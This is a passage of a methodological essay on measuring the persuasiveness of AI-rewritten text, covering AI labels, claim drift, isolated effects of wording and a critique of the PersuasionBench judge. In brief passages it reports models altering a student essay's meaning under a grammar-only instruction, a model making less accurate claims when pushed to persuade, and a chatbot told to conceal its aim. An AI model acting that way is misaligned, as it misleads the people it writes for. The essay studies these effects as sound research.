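Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, describe a general form of this problem. When an experiment changes one attribute in a description, people also revise their beliefs about other attributes. For example, if a survey calls an imaginary country a democracy, respondents imagine it in a different part of the world. A researcher trying to measure the effect of democracy alone then also measures some of the effect of geography. Similarly, changing the phrasing of a message also changes the author people imagine.

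The problem is probably worst for anonymous authors, because readers have only the text to judge them by. Residents already have an opinion of their health department, and one elegant notice won't do much to raise it. But the problem can affect known sources too, because residents may take a notice full of spelling mistakes for a scam and not believe that the department sent it.

One reply is that the matched pair correctly measures the whole effect of replacing one text with another under a given name. On this view, sounding educated is one of the effects of good wording, and an organisation that adopts a model gets that benefit along with the rest. Researchers who study the causal effects of text recognise this whole effect as a separate quantity. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) separates the effect of exposing people to documents that have some feature from the effect of the feature itself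 as readers experience it. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) similarly distinguishes a writer's use of a property, such as politeness, from a reader's perception of it.

The total effect is the better measure for most decisions about models. A health department choosing between two models wants to know how many people will come, and a regulator worried about fraud wants to know how many will pay. Neither needs to know how much of the effect comes from the reader's impression of the author. However, the score applies only to the source used in the test. If a model's advantage comes largely from making strangers sound educated, it may shrink when the model writes for a professor, whom readers already assume is educated.

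### Separating wording from the impression it gives

The other reply is to measure what readers think of the source and take that part out. This would answer a narrower question, namely how persuasive the phrasing would be if it left the reader's opinion of the speaker alone. Let R(text, impression) be the average response to a text among readers who hold a given impression of its source. The difference between texts A and B then splits into two parts:

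R(B, impression from B) − R(A, impression from A)

= [R(B, impression from B) − R(B, impression from A)] + [R(B, impression from A) − R(A, impression from A)]

The first bracket is the part of the wording's effect that works through readers' impression of the author, and the second is the rest. Suppose text A moves readers by 3 points and text B by 5. If B would move readers by 3.5 points when they held the impression that A gives, then the impression accounts for 1.5 of the 2-point difference. If B would move them by 4.8, the impression accounts for only 0.2. An experiment that only assigns texts can't measure this hypothetical shift, because nobody reads B and comes away with the impression from A. The researcher has to infer it from differences among readers of the same text, some of whom think more highly of the author than others.

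That inference requires more than random assignment of the texts. Among people who read the same text, nothing unmeasured can affect both their opinion of the author and their response. A trusting reader, for example, may admire the author and accept the argument without the admiration causing the acceptance. The wording also can't have some other effect that influences both. Clarity could violate this condition, because a clear paragraph makes its author look clever and is also easier to follow.

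The ratings also have to be valid, and asking for them either before or after recording the response can introduce bias. Asking first draws readers' attention to the author and may change their response. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests asking afterwards to avoid this bias. But readers who have just changed their minds may then decide that the author must have been an expert, which reverses cause and effect.

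That work also describes a way to estimate the effect of a perceived feature without assuming that readers with different perceptions are otherwise alike. It uses the actual feature of the text as an instrument, meaning a source of variation that changes the perception and affects the outcome only through that perception. Using the method here would require assuming that wording persuades people only by improving their opinion of the author, so it can't be used to measure how much of the effect passes through that opinion.

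A more promising approach is to tell readers of both texts about the author, for example that she is a retired nurse with a degree in public health. Readers then have less to infer from the wording, so the remaining difference between the texts is closer to the effect of phrasing alone. If text B leads by 2 points without the biography and by 1.2 with it, the 0.8-point drop suggests that impressions of the author matter. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* examines designs of this kind. They need weaker assumptions than an analysis of measured impressions, but they can't separate the effect that passes through the impression from an interaction between the wording and the biography. For example, the lead might shrink because text B's style suits a nurse less well than it suits an unknown author. Readers also have to believe the biography, and it has to cover the traits that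 matter to them.

A researcher might instead try to remove the unwanted impression from the text. Röttger and colleagues tried this with perceived extremity in a study of 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. Telling the models to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. The researchers then had each model write ten candidate paragraphs and used a program trained on the earlier ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent stance. This cut the shift in extremity by 55%, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also cut the gains in confidence and clarity by 27% each and made writers less willing to use the result. Readers' impressions of a text and its author change together, so a rewrite that keeps the author's image constant will usually lose some of the qualities that a test of wording is meant to measure.

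### Changing the label and keeping the text

The effect of the source is easier to isolate than the effect of an impression, because a researcher can change the name above a text without changing the text. For questions about an author's gender, *Some Reflections on Drawing Causal Inference using Textual Data* (2022) recommends shifting the focus to the gender viewers perceive. An experimenter can't change the gender of the person who wrote a post, but can change the icon beside it and so change what viewers believe.

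Most recent experiments of this kind test whether people respond differently to a text when they think an AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The message was labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human policy expert, or given no author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that chance could easily explain, and by almost the same amount with the AI label as with no label. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief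 does not explain why the labels had so little effect.

The result does not rule out a modest effect. The 95% confidence interval for the AI label against the human label runs from −2.89 to +0.80 points, so the AI label could have reduced the messages' persuasive effect by more than a quarter. Both labels also described an expert, and a plainer "written by AI" label might have made the messages less persuasive.

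Results from studies of conversations are less consistent. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had a model argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that each of 955 participants held. The model was equally effective whether the researchers introduced it as an AI or as an "expert". Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar procedure for theories about COVID-19. Participants' confidence in the theory fell more when they thought they were debating a person (13.8 points more than in a control group) than when they thought they were debating an AI (7.9 points more), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

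Some of that gap may come from the analysis. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, roughly a third of the human-label group, but made no equivalent exclusion from the AI group. Those who remained in the human-label group may have been more trusting in general. They resembled the excluded participants in age, education and initial belief, but these measures don't capture trust. The gap may also reflect the topic, since people may care more about who is advising them when the subject is their health.

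A label can also fail because people already know the source. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Attitudes moved by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. But at least 98% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. The label had not changed the perceived source, so the experiment provides little evidence about what would happen if it did. In the study by Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, 39% of readers who saw no label thought a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

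Information about the source's motives has a much larger effect. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Participants who had first read a strong warning that it was biased against their own party changed their minds 28% less than those who saw no warning. Participants in both experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and the added information changed their view of its motives, so *displayed source* has to cover apparent motives as well as a name.

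These conversations did not keep the text the same, even though the model's instructions were identical. Participants who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more, so the model would have had to give them different answers. Only a fixed message, such as those used by Gallegos and colleagues, completely isolates the effect of the source.

### Labels and liking

AI labels have clearer effects on which text people prefer. In Palmer and Spirling (2024), judges who didn't know who had written what found a model's political arguments at least as convincing as human crowd workers', while judges who did know preferred the human arguments. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people choosing between literary passages picked the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 61.5% when the label falsely credited a human. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) also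 found that raters favoured whichever text had the human label, even after the researchers had swapped the labels.

The penalty is not universal. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) found no reliable effect of labels on how much 254 readers enjoyed a very short story or how creative they found it, although readers assumed that a human author had spent far longer on it. Labels can also change beliefs, at least for pictures. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, a label on a social media post with an AI-generated image reduced belief in the post's main claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. An image often serves as evidence that something happened, and learning that it is artificial destroys that evidence, but an argument for paying student athletes is no weaker because a machine wrote it.

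Because of this difference between liking and persuasion, a label on one of two texts can change which one judges choose as more persuasive, even when it would have little effect on anyone's opinion of the policy. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. Judges can also recognise a model's style without a label, so a model that writes in an unmistakably artificial way may lose votes for that reason alone.

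Tests that measure attitudes are safer, but letting labels vary is still risky even when a study finds no significant label effect. In the persuasion study by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted paragraphs beat human ones by 1.41 points, which is only about half of the largest label effect consistent with the data from Gallegos and colleagues. Differences between two good models may be even smaller. A comparison of models should therefore present every text under the same stated source, and ask readers who they think wrote it after they have responded.

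## Holding the claim fixed while the wording changes

Putting the same name above two texts controls for the displayed source, but a matched pair also needs both texts to make the same claim. The Twitter study relied on a shared link to match claims, and later work has relied on text similarity scores, but neither method guarantees that the claims are the same.

### Three pairs that don't match

Tan and colleagues give an example of a controlled pair in which one of CNN's Twitter accounts posted the same story twice. The story was about Paula Broadwell, David Petraeus's biographer, whose affair with him led him to resign as CIA director in November 2012. The first tweet read "After Petraeus scandal, Paula Broadwell looks to recapture 'normal life'" and got 5 retweets. The second got 29 and reported that CNN's security blog had received photos of Broadwell "as she and her family fight media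 portrayal of her".

Someone who saw only the first tweet would not learn about the photos, the family or the dispute with the media. The tweets could also give readers different opinions of Broadwell, because one shows her moving on from a scandal and the other shows her resisting unfair coverage. One person the researchers asked found the word "scandal" more attention-grabbing. Another preferred the second tweet because it revealed more about the article, which is a judgement about content. The gap of 24 retweets could come from the extra news, the phrasing or both.

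Another pair in the same table changes the request. A music shop's account first asked followers to help support local food trucks, then asked them to sign a petition. The first tweet got 2 retweets and the second got 13.

*Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) introduced PersuasionBench, a benchmark that draws on pairs of tweets by the same company or organisation. For most types of pair, the benchmark required similar text instead of a shared link. A program converts each tweet into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The two pairs below come from categories that required a score above 0.8.

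In one pair, Southern Utah University offered students "some things to do after finals this week" and wished them well. In the version that got more likes, it invited them to warm up over the winter break at one of ten hot springs near Cedar City. The second tweet is more specific because it names an activity and a place. In the other pair, Microsoft's account for partner companies first recommended using search rankings and web traffic trends to improve marketing. The more popular version recommended choosing a modern website platform and doing keyword research, which a company could do without following the first tweet's advice.

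Embeddings tend to place texts on related subjects close together, whether or not the texts agree. "The clinic is open on Saturday" and "The clinic is not open on Saturday" contradict each other but share a subject and nearly every word. The pairs that Singh and colleagues present show that the filter lets such mismatches through. Because they chose those pairs as illustrations, the pairs don't show how common mismatches are among the 1.57 million in the dataset.

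### Three standards for a matching claim

How serious a mismatch is depends on how closely the claims have to match. Three standards are useful here.

*Strict matching* requires readers to take the same facts, reasons and requests from both messages, including any that are only implied. *Moderate matching* requires every fact, reason and request in one message to appear in the other or follow from it, but allows differences in emphasis. *Loose matching* requires only that both messages promote the same conclusion or action, so the facts and reasons can differ.

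The table applies these standards to four edits of the flu notice "Free flu shots at the library this Saturday, 9 to 1. No appointment needed."

| Edit | Change to the notice | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "Booking" replaces "appointment" | Match | Match | Match |
| Reordering | "No appointment needed" moves to the front | Match | Match | Match |
| Changed emphasis | The notice now opens with "Only four hours" | No match | Match | Match |
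| Added statistic | A new sentence reports that flu put sixty residents in hospital last winter | No match | No match | Match |

The four hours can be worked out from the opening times, so the changed emphasis adds no new fact. But it suggests that residents could miss their chance, so it fails the strict standard. Synonyms and reorderings can fail too. Replacing "free" with "affordable" changes the price, and "she had the shot and fell ill" suggests a different cause from "she fell ill and had the shot".

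Changes in certainty are easy to miss. One PersuasionBench pair goes from photos that "may just convince you about climate change" to pictures that "will convince you". The pair fails the moderate standard because the second statement can be false when the first is true. In another pair, on technology purchases by older Americans, the more popular tweet adds percentages for each type of device, so the two tweets match only loosely.

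The CNN tweets also fail the moderate standard. They match loosely if the goal is to get people to read the article, but not if it is to shape their opinion of Broadwell. In the university and Microsoft pairs, the two messages recommend different actions, so they match only if the goal is as broad as getting students to enjoy their holidays or companies to improve their marketing.

Moderate matching is the most useful standard for a test of wording. Strict matching would exclude much of what writers do with tone and emphasis, since a phrase that changes people's responses often does so by changing what they infer. Loose matching allows a reworded version to introduce new evidence. The conversation experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues meet only the loose standard, because persuaders chose their own arguments.

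### Whether framing counts as wording

Singh and colleagues motivate their benchmark with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on a medical programme for 600 people. More people favoured the programme when told that it would save 200 than when told that 400 would die. If exactly 200 live and the other 400 die, each description follows from the other, so the pair passes the moderate standard and this kind of framing counts as wording.

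The pair may still fail the strict standard, because some readers could take "saves 200" to mean at least 200 and "400 will die" to mean at least 400. For those readers, the two versions would describe different outcomes. A tester can remove that ambiguity by giving both numbers in both versions and changing only which comes first.

"Framing" can also mean choosing which facts to present. Singh and colleagues give the example of two iPhone advertisements, one about battery life and one about the camera. Neither claim follows from the other, so this kind of framing changes the claim.

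Their other example is an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people asked to use a photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of those they asked agreed. Agreement rose to 93% when the request ended "because I need to make copies" and to 94% when it ended "because I am in a rush". Singh and colleagues describe all three requests as similar in meaning, but being in a rush is a new reason, so that version fails the moderate standard. Asking to use a photocopier already implies needing to make copies, so the comparison between 60% and 93% is a fair test of wording, and it accounts for nearly all of the effect.

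### What else changes in a clean rewrite

Even a rewrite that preserves every claim usually changes length, tone, vocabulary and certainty together. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to an AI conference and gave the results to other language models to review. One rewrite of each paper was meant to sound less confident without changing the science. It raised the frequency of hedges, such as "appears" or "tends to", from 1.5 to 13.6 per thousand words, and a measure of vocabulary diversity from 60.8 to 62.9. A separate rewrite aimed at richer vocabulary reached only 63.9 on that measure.

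Texts written to persuade also differ in several features at once. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that the models' messages were longer and more complex than people's, expressed more conviction and contained fewer hedges. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026), the model Llama 3.3 rewrote texts to make them more persuasive. The rewritten texts differed from human persuasive texts by 0.88 standard deviations in words per sentence and by 0.67 in adjectives. If such a text persuades more people than another, that result alone can't show which feature was responsible. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that adjusting for hedges and intensifying words did not reduce AI's advantage over people, although confidence had been a plausible explanation.

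Length is a particular problem when the listener is another model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The persuading model persuaded the listener in 46.3% of cases when it sent only its final argument and in 65.8% when it sent its reasoning too. Most of that gain remained when meaningless filler of the same length replaced the reasoning (62.3%), and repeating the conclusion to fill the space produced a higher rate than the reasoning did (70.9%). Content did matter, because reasoning borrowed from a different model cut the rate to 32.4%.

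People would probably respond differently to a page of filler, but these results are a strong reason to compare texts of similar length when a model is the listener or judge. However, a writer who has to cut twenty words to meet a limit may drop a fact.

### Natural and isolated effects

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish two effects of a text attribute. The *natural effect* includes the effects of whatever usually comes with the attribute. The *isolated effect* is the effect of the attribute alone, with the rest of the text the same on average. In film scripts, for example, humour tends to come with optimism, so the natural effect of humour on audiences includes some of the effect of optimism, while the isolated effect does not.

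In symbols, let R(1, rest) be the average response to a text that has the attribute and R(0, rest) the response to one that lacks it, where "rest" stands for everything else in the text. The isolated effect is

average of [R(1, rest) − R(0, rest)]

where both terms use the same mixture of "rest". The natural effect lets the mixture differ between texts with and without the attribute, as it does in ordinary writing.

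Suppose 80% of urgent flu notices mention a deadline, compared with 20% of calm ones. Suppose also that a deadline raises attendance by 5 percentage points and an urgent tone raises it by 1. The natural effect of urgency is then 1 + 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4 points, but the isolated effect is 1. A researcher who compared existing notices would attribute all 4 points to tone, although 3 of them come from the deadlines, which are claims rather than wording.

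The isolated effect also depends on the mix of texts. If urgency adds 1 point to a notice without a deadline and 3 points to one with a deadline, its isolated effect is 2 points when half the notices have deadlines and 2.6 when 80% do. A study should therefore report which texts it averaged over.

Lin and colleagues estimate isolated effects from existing texts, using a numerical summary of everything except the attribute. If the summary omits something that affects readers and tends to accompany the attribute, the estimate is biased. A richer summary captures more but makes it harder to find texts that differ only in the attribute. If every urgent notice has a deadline and no calm one does, researchers can't use those notices to separate the effect of urgency from that of the deadline. Lin and colleagues also provide measures of how much omitted information would reverse an estimate's sign.

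### Rewriting both sides

Creating the pairs avoids the search for comparable texts, but the rewriter introduces changes of its own. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with reward models, programs that score a language model's answers and are often used in its training. To measure how much a reward model responds to one attribute of a text, the researchers used GPT-4o to change that attribute, but GPT-4o also corrected typos and made other unrequested edits.

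To fix this, the researchers have GPT-4o rewrite each text twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other and ignore the original. Because GPT-4o wrote both, its general habits should affect both.

The researchers tested the method on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which should not matter. One review, which began "It wsa great to see" and contained many other typos, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two texts would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o then restored "It was" at the start, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across many reviews, the error from comparing originals with their rewrites grew as the researchers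 added more typos to the reviews that began with a vowel, while the estimate from comparing two rewrites stayed near zero.

Real reward models appeared to favour length strongly in comparisons of existing long and short answers, but much less strongly with double rewriting.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must be equally likely in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the effect of the attribute instead of interacting with it. Typo fixes probably meet the first assumption, but claim drift often won't. A model asked to sound confident may delete "perhaps", and the same model asked to sound tentative may insert it. Because these changes are opposites, they add to the measured difference.

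Macharla Vasu and colleagues used a related design, in which one model rewrote each paper in a confident and a tentative version. Language models acting as reviewers consistently favoured the confident versions. The rewriter's general polish can't easily explain this preference, because the same model wrote both versions, but a difference in what the versions appeared to claim still could.

Double rewriting works for measuring the effect of an attribute such as urgency, but it can't be used in the same way to rank writers. If a third model rewrote the texts of models A and B before anyone judged them, it would erase some of the differences in wording that the test was supposed to measure.

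### Checking for claim drift

The easiest precaution is to tell the rewriter not to change the meaning, but it is unreliable. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with expert feedback and one of several editing instructions. One student had argued that the perks of the cars do not outweigh the cons and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the student's comparison. It also added that the country would not be ready "until we can implement them efficiently".

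The feedback covered content as well as grammar, so it may have encouraged some of these changes. The models were also small, and larger ones may better follow the instruction to make minimal edits. Still, even with that instruction, the models changed the essays more than the students did in their own revisions.

Similarity scores are the most common automatic check, but they are weak in the cases that matter. All four kinds of rewrite by Macharla Vasu and colleagues scored between 0.997 and 0.999 for similarity to the original papers. AlignScore, a program that estimates whether one text is factually consistent with another, gave them between 0.895 and 0.982, and the low-confidence versions scored lowest. When the researchers removed hedges and intensifiers before scoring, the low-confidence figure rose to 0.935, so the added hedges explain only part of the low score. Whether those hedges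 count as drift depends on whether certainty is treated as part of the claim. "The method works" and "the method appears to work" differ in certainty, and a careful reader would act on them differently.

Checks that look directly for changes in meaning find more. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), such a check flagged 26.3% of the rewrites in one condition, 22.9% in a second and fewer than 10% in each of the others. The study's conclusions held after the researchers removed the flagged rewrites. These flag rates are not error rates, because the check may have flagged some faithful rewrites and missed some that changed the meaning.

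Another option is to count the factual claims in each text. In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, counts by GPT-4o correlated at 0.87 with counts by professional fact-checkers. That is good enough to compare large groups of texts, but it leaves about a quarter of the variation unexplained, so the counts are weak evidence about any single pair. Two texts with the same count can also make different claims, because a rewrite can replace one fact with another.

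The most reliable approach is probably to list the facts, reasons and requests in the base text before rewriting it. People who don't know which model wrote each version can then mark which items remain, which are stated with more or less certainty, and what is new. The tester can measure their error rate by mixing in some rewrites with deliberately altered claims and some faithful ones.

The checkers' error rate matters because some models change the claim more often than others when rewriting. Suppose checkers catch 80% of the rewrites that change the claim and wrongly reject 5% of those that don't. If 30% of model A's rewrites and 10% of model B's change the claim, then among the rewrites that pass, about 8% of A's and 2% of B's will still contain an altered claim. If the altered claims tend to be more persuasive, the comparison will still unfairly favor A.

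### When added facts do the persuading

Holding claims fixed may remove most of what makes AI persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the model one of eight persuasion strategies in each conversation. Telling the model to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60 points, which is 27% more. Some other strategies, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

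The researchers also counted checkable claims. Across the strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all their conditions, and 75% among those that used models with the developers' own training.

The 2026 conversation study found an even closer relationship between the number of checkable claims and persuasiveness. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, a line fitted to the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89). Claims predicted persuasiveness better than word count did. The AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and became 4.2 points less persuasive, which left it level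 with coached expert debaters.

Neither study assigned the number of claims at random. The 2025 experiments randomised the instructions, but an instruction to use facts also changes a model's tone, structure and choice of argument. In the 2026 study, the limit on the AI cut its messages from 294 words to 55 and made people wait about 92 seconds for each reply, so length, speed and claims changed together. An R² calculated from 13 group averages is also weak evidence of how well claims predict the outcome of one conversation.

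Some results suggest that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, the researchers trained a program to pick the most persuasive of several replies. Using it with open models added 1.15 claims per conversation and 2.32 points of persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35 of those points. In 2026, coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims without a significant gain in persuasiveness, although they started from only about three claims per conversation.

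*Just the Facts* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. The experiment randomly assigned some people to an AI that tried to reduce their belief in a conspiracy theory without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments. This AI was 7.17 points less effective than the standard version. An AI that could give facts but was not instructed to persuade did about as well as the standard version. Another version made about a third fewer claims, with no clear loss of effectiveness. This is good evidence that content matters, but it suggests that the relevance of facts and arguments may matter more than their number. The version without facts also lacked reasoned arguments, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

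### The uses of a wording-only score

A test that fixes the claims does not measure a model's ability to find facts, choose among them, make them up or answer a particular person's doubts. In the 2025 experiments, instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced the share of its claims that were accurate from 78% to 62%. A wording-only score would not reflect this drop, so a low score is not evidence that a model is safe from misuse.

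The score is still useful when someone else decides what a message may claim. For example, a health department may have a doctor approve every fact in its flu notice before a model edits the text. The same applies to medicine leaflets, official summaries of ballot measures and product warnings. A model that makes one of these texts more persuasive by adding a statistic has failed at the task.

A test with fixed facts is also useful alongside one in which models choose their own. Suppose model A beats model B by 4 points when both choose their facts freely and by 0.5 points when both must use the same facts. Most of A's advantage then depends on its choice of content. But the 3.5-point difference may not come only from A choosing better facts, because A may also be better at phrasing facts it chose than facts it was given.

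## Scoring models on rewrites of the same text

To turn the matched pair into a test of models, a tester gives every model the same base text, such as the flu notice, asks for a more persuasive version and scores the results. The common base text matters because some texts are easier to improve than others. If model A raises a dull notice from 20 to 50 on some scale of persuasiveness, and model B raises a good one from 45 to 60, A has made the bigger improvement but written the worse text. When both models rewrite the same notice, its own quality cancels:

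(A's version − base text) − (B's version − base text) = A's version − B's version

Scoring is the difficult part. The health department could send each version to a random part of its mailing list, but comparing fifteen models on 200 texts would mean testing 3,000 versions. Researchers have therefore trained programs to predict which version would be more persuasive. PersuasionBench uses a scorer trained on Twitter likes. The other main design, Persuasive-Pairs, uses one trained on people's opinions of which of two texts sounds more persuasive.

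### From company tweets to 1.58 million pairs

Singh and colleagues built PersuasionBench in 2024 from company accounts' tweets, because a company's products change slowly and its marketing staff often advertise the same thing in several ways. They collected 180 million tweets posted from 2007 to January 2023. They dropped replies, tweets from before 2015, and tweets with fewer than five words or fewer than four likes. They also removed accounts that averaged more than ten tweets a day or often shared news, since likes on news depend heavily on timing. That left 3.9 million tweets from 2,245 accounts.

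Two tweets could form a pair if the same account had posted them within 45 days of each other, their content was similar enough, and one had clearly more likes. About two thirds of the pairs needed a text similarity score above 0.8. Most of the others needed only a score above 0.6, but the texts also had to have many characters in common. This produced 1.58 million pairs, with a single tweet appearing up to 20 times. Another 135,000 pairs, from different accounts of the same company, are for a separate task of adapting a tweet to a new audience.

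These rules are much looser than those of Tan and colleagues, who required the same link and a gap of at most 12 hours. Here the gap can be as long as 45 days, and only 241,000 of the pairs had to share a link. Only 428,000 pairs, or 27%, compare two tweets without images. In the largest group, with 701,000 pairs, at least one tweet has an image, so the image may explain the difference in likes.

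### Choosing and rewriting

In the choosing task, a model is given both tweets in a pair, along with the account name and posting dates, and must pick which one got more likes. The researchers show each pair in both orders. Random guessing would be right half the time.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, was right 57% to 58% of the time without examples and 60% to 62% with ten. The researchers also trained Vicuna-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on tweets from their collection. The trained model was right on 80.9% of randomly sampled test pairs, 77.3% of pairs from companies not in its training data and 78.2% of pairs from later dates.

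These scores are well above the 66.5% that the classifier by Tan and colleagues reached. A larger model and far more training data probably account for some of the gap, but the looser pairs may also make the task easier. When two tweets advertise different things, a program can often pick the winner by topic, because a prize contest attracts more likes than advice on web design. The posting dates could also help by showing which tweet coincided with a holiday or a product launch.

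In the rewriting task, the model receives the less popular tweet and writes a version that should get more likes. Some prompts tell it to keep the original message, while others also let it improve the "content" slightly, which makes it more likely to change the tweet's claims. In a 2025 revision of the paper, Singh and colleagues reported an 88.3% factual match between rewrites and originals, as judged by GPT-4o.

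The researchers used a judge model, called the Oracle, to predict which of two versions would do better, without posting the rewrites on Twitter. They ran these comparisons as a tournament and converted the results into Elo ratings.

Elo is a rating system from chess. A winner takes points from the loser, and takes more for beating a stronger opponent. After enough games, the difference between two ratings predicts how often each player will win:

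chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings mean even odds, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The tournament also included the more and less popular human tweets as reference points. The table gives the 2024 results. Its last column uses the formula to calculate each entrant's expected win rate against the less popular human tweet.

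| Entrant | Choosing accuracy | Overall Elo rating | Expected wins against the less popular tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| More popular human tweet | – | 1357 | 90% |
| Trained 13-billion-parameter model, three rounds of rewriting | 77–81% | 1304 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 57–62% | 1251 | 83% |
| GPT-4 | 52–56% | 1213 | 79% |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 47–54% | 1187 | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44–52% | 1092 | 66% |
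| Less popular human tweet | – | 979 | 50% |
| Vicuna-1.5 before training | 40–51% | 877 | 36% |

None of these models is current, so the ranking is useful mainly as an example of the method. Llama 3 did only slightly better than chance at the choosing task, yet the judge preferred its rewrites to the original tweets about three times in four. Improving a weak tweet may not require predicting likes, or the judge may simply prefer polished writing.

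The abstract of the 2025 version reverses one of the results. It says GPT-4o loses to the best human persuader only 36% of the time, but the ratings imply that GPT-4o wins about 35% of the time, which matches the main text. The "best human" is the more popular tweet in each pair, not a marketer who tried to beat the model.

Elo ratings don't show how much better a text is. A version that would always get one more like than its rival gets the same rating as one that would always get a thousand more. The ratings also depend on which competitors are in the tournament. For this reason, Dementaviciute and colleagues excluded tournaments from their comparison of nine automated methods, which does not include PersuasionBench.

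### What the judge can inflate

The researchers trained the judge, another 13-billion-parameter model, on the whole dataset, including the test pairs. They defend this in the 2025 version, saying that the judge should measure rewrites under ideal conditions and that its rankings agree with results on other tasks.

The judge had trained on the test pairs, so it may have memorised the answers, but its choosing scores suggest that it did so only slightly. It picked the right tweet about 81% to 82% of the time, one to four points more than the trained model, which had not seen those pairs. The judge was therefore still wrong almost one time in five, despite having trained on the pairs.

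Memory matters more when a rewrite is compared with a human tweet. The judge has learned that the base tweet did badly and its partner did well, regardless of why. If the partner got 300 likes because a celebrity shared it, the judge may attribute them to the text, and no rewrite can benefit from that share. The judge would then favor rewrites too often over the base tweet and too rarely over its partner. This could help explain why, according to the judge, GPT-4 tended to improve tweets that had few likes and to make popular tweets worse.

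The overlap between the judge and the trained model is a more serious problem, because both learned from the same tweets and belong to the same model family. If the judge wrongly learned that exclamation marks win likes, the trained model probably learned to write more of them, while GPT-4o had no such training. If the two models were equally good, but a shared habit like this gave the trained model 15% of their contests and they split the rest evenly, the trained model would win 57.5% of the time. That is close to the 58% implied by its actual lead of 53 points over GPT-4o.

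This weakens the paper's main policy argument, that laws singling out models by the computing power used to train them will miss some of the risk, because a small model with the right training can be more persuasive than a much larger one. The PersuasionBench ranking is weak evidence for that argument, since a bias in the judge could produce the small model's whole lead. The argument may still be right. In 2025 experiments with human participants, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a program trained to pick persuasive replies made open models more persuasive.

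The researchers could reduce the overlap by training the judge and the competing models on different companies. Even then, the judge's accuracy on human tweets may not carry over to tweets by models, because it has learned almost entirely from human writing. Nearly all the tweets in the collection date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Unequal exposure

One of the paper's example pairs shows that tweets with the same wording can get very different numbers of likes. In May 2017, an account for AMD's professional graphics cards posted a sentence about the Radeon Vega Frontier Edition and got 9 likes. Six weeks later it posted the same sentence with a different link and got 304. The second tweet appeared on the day the card went on sale, which is a more likely explanation for the difference than anything in the text.

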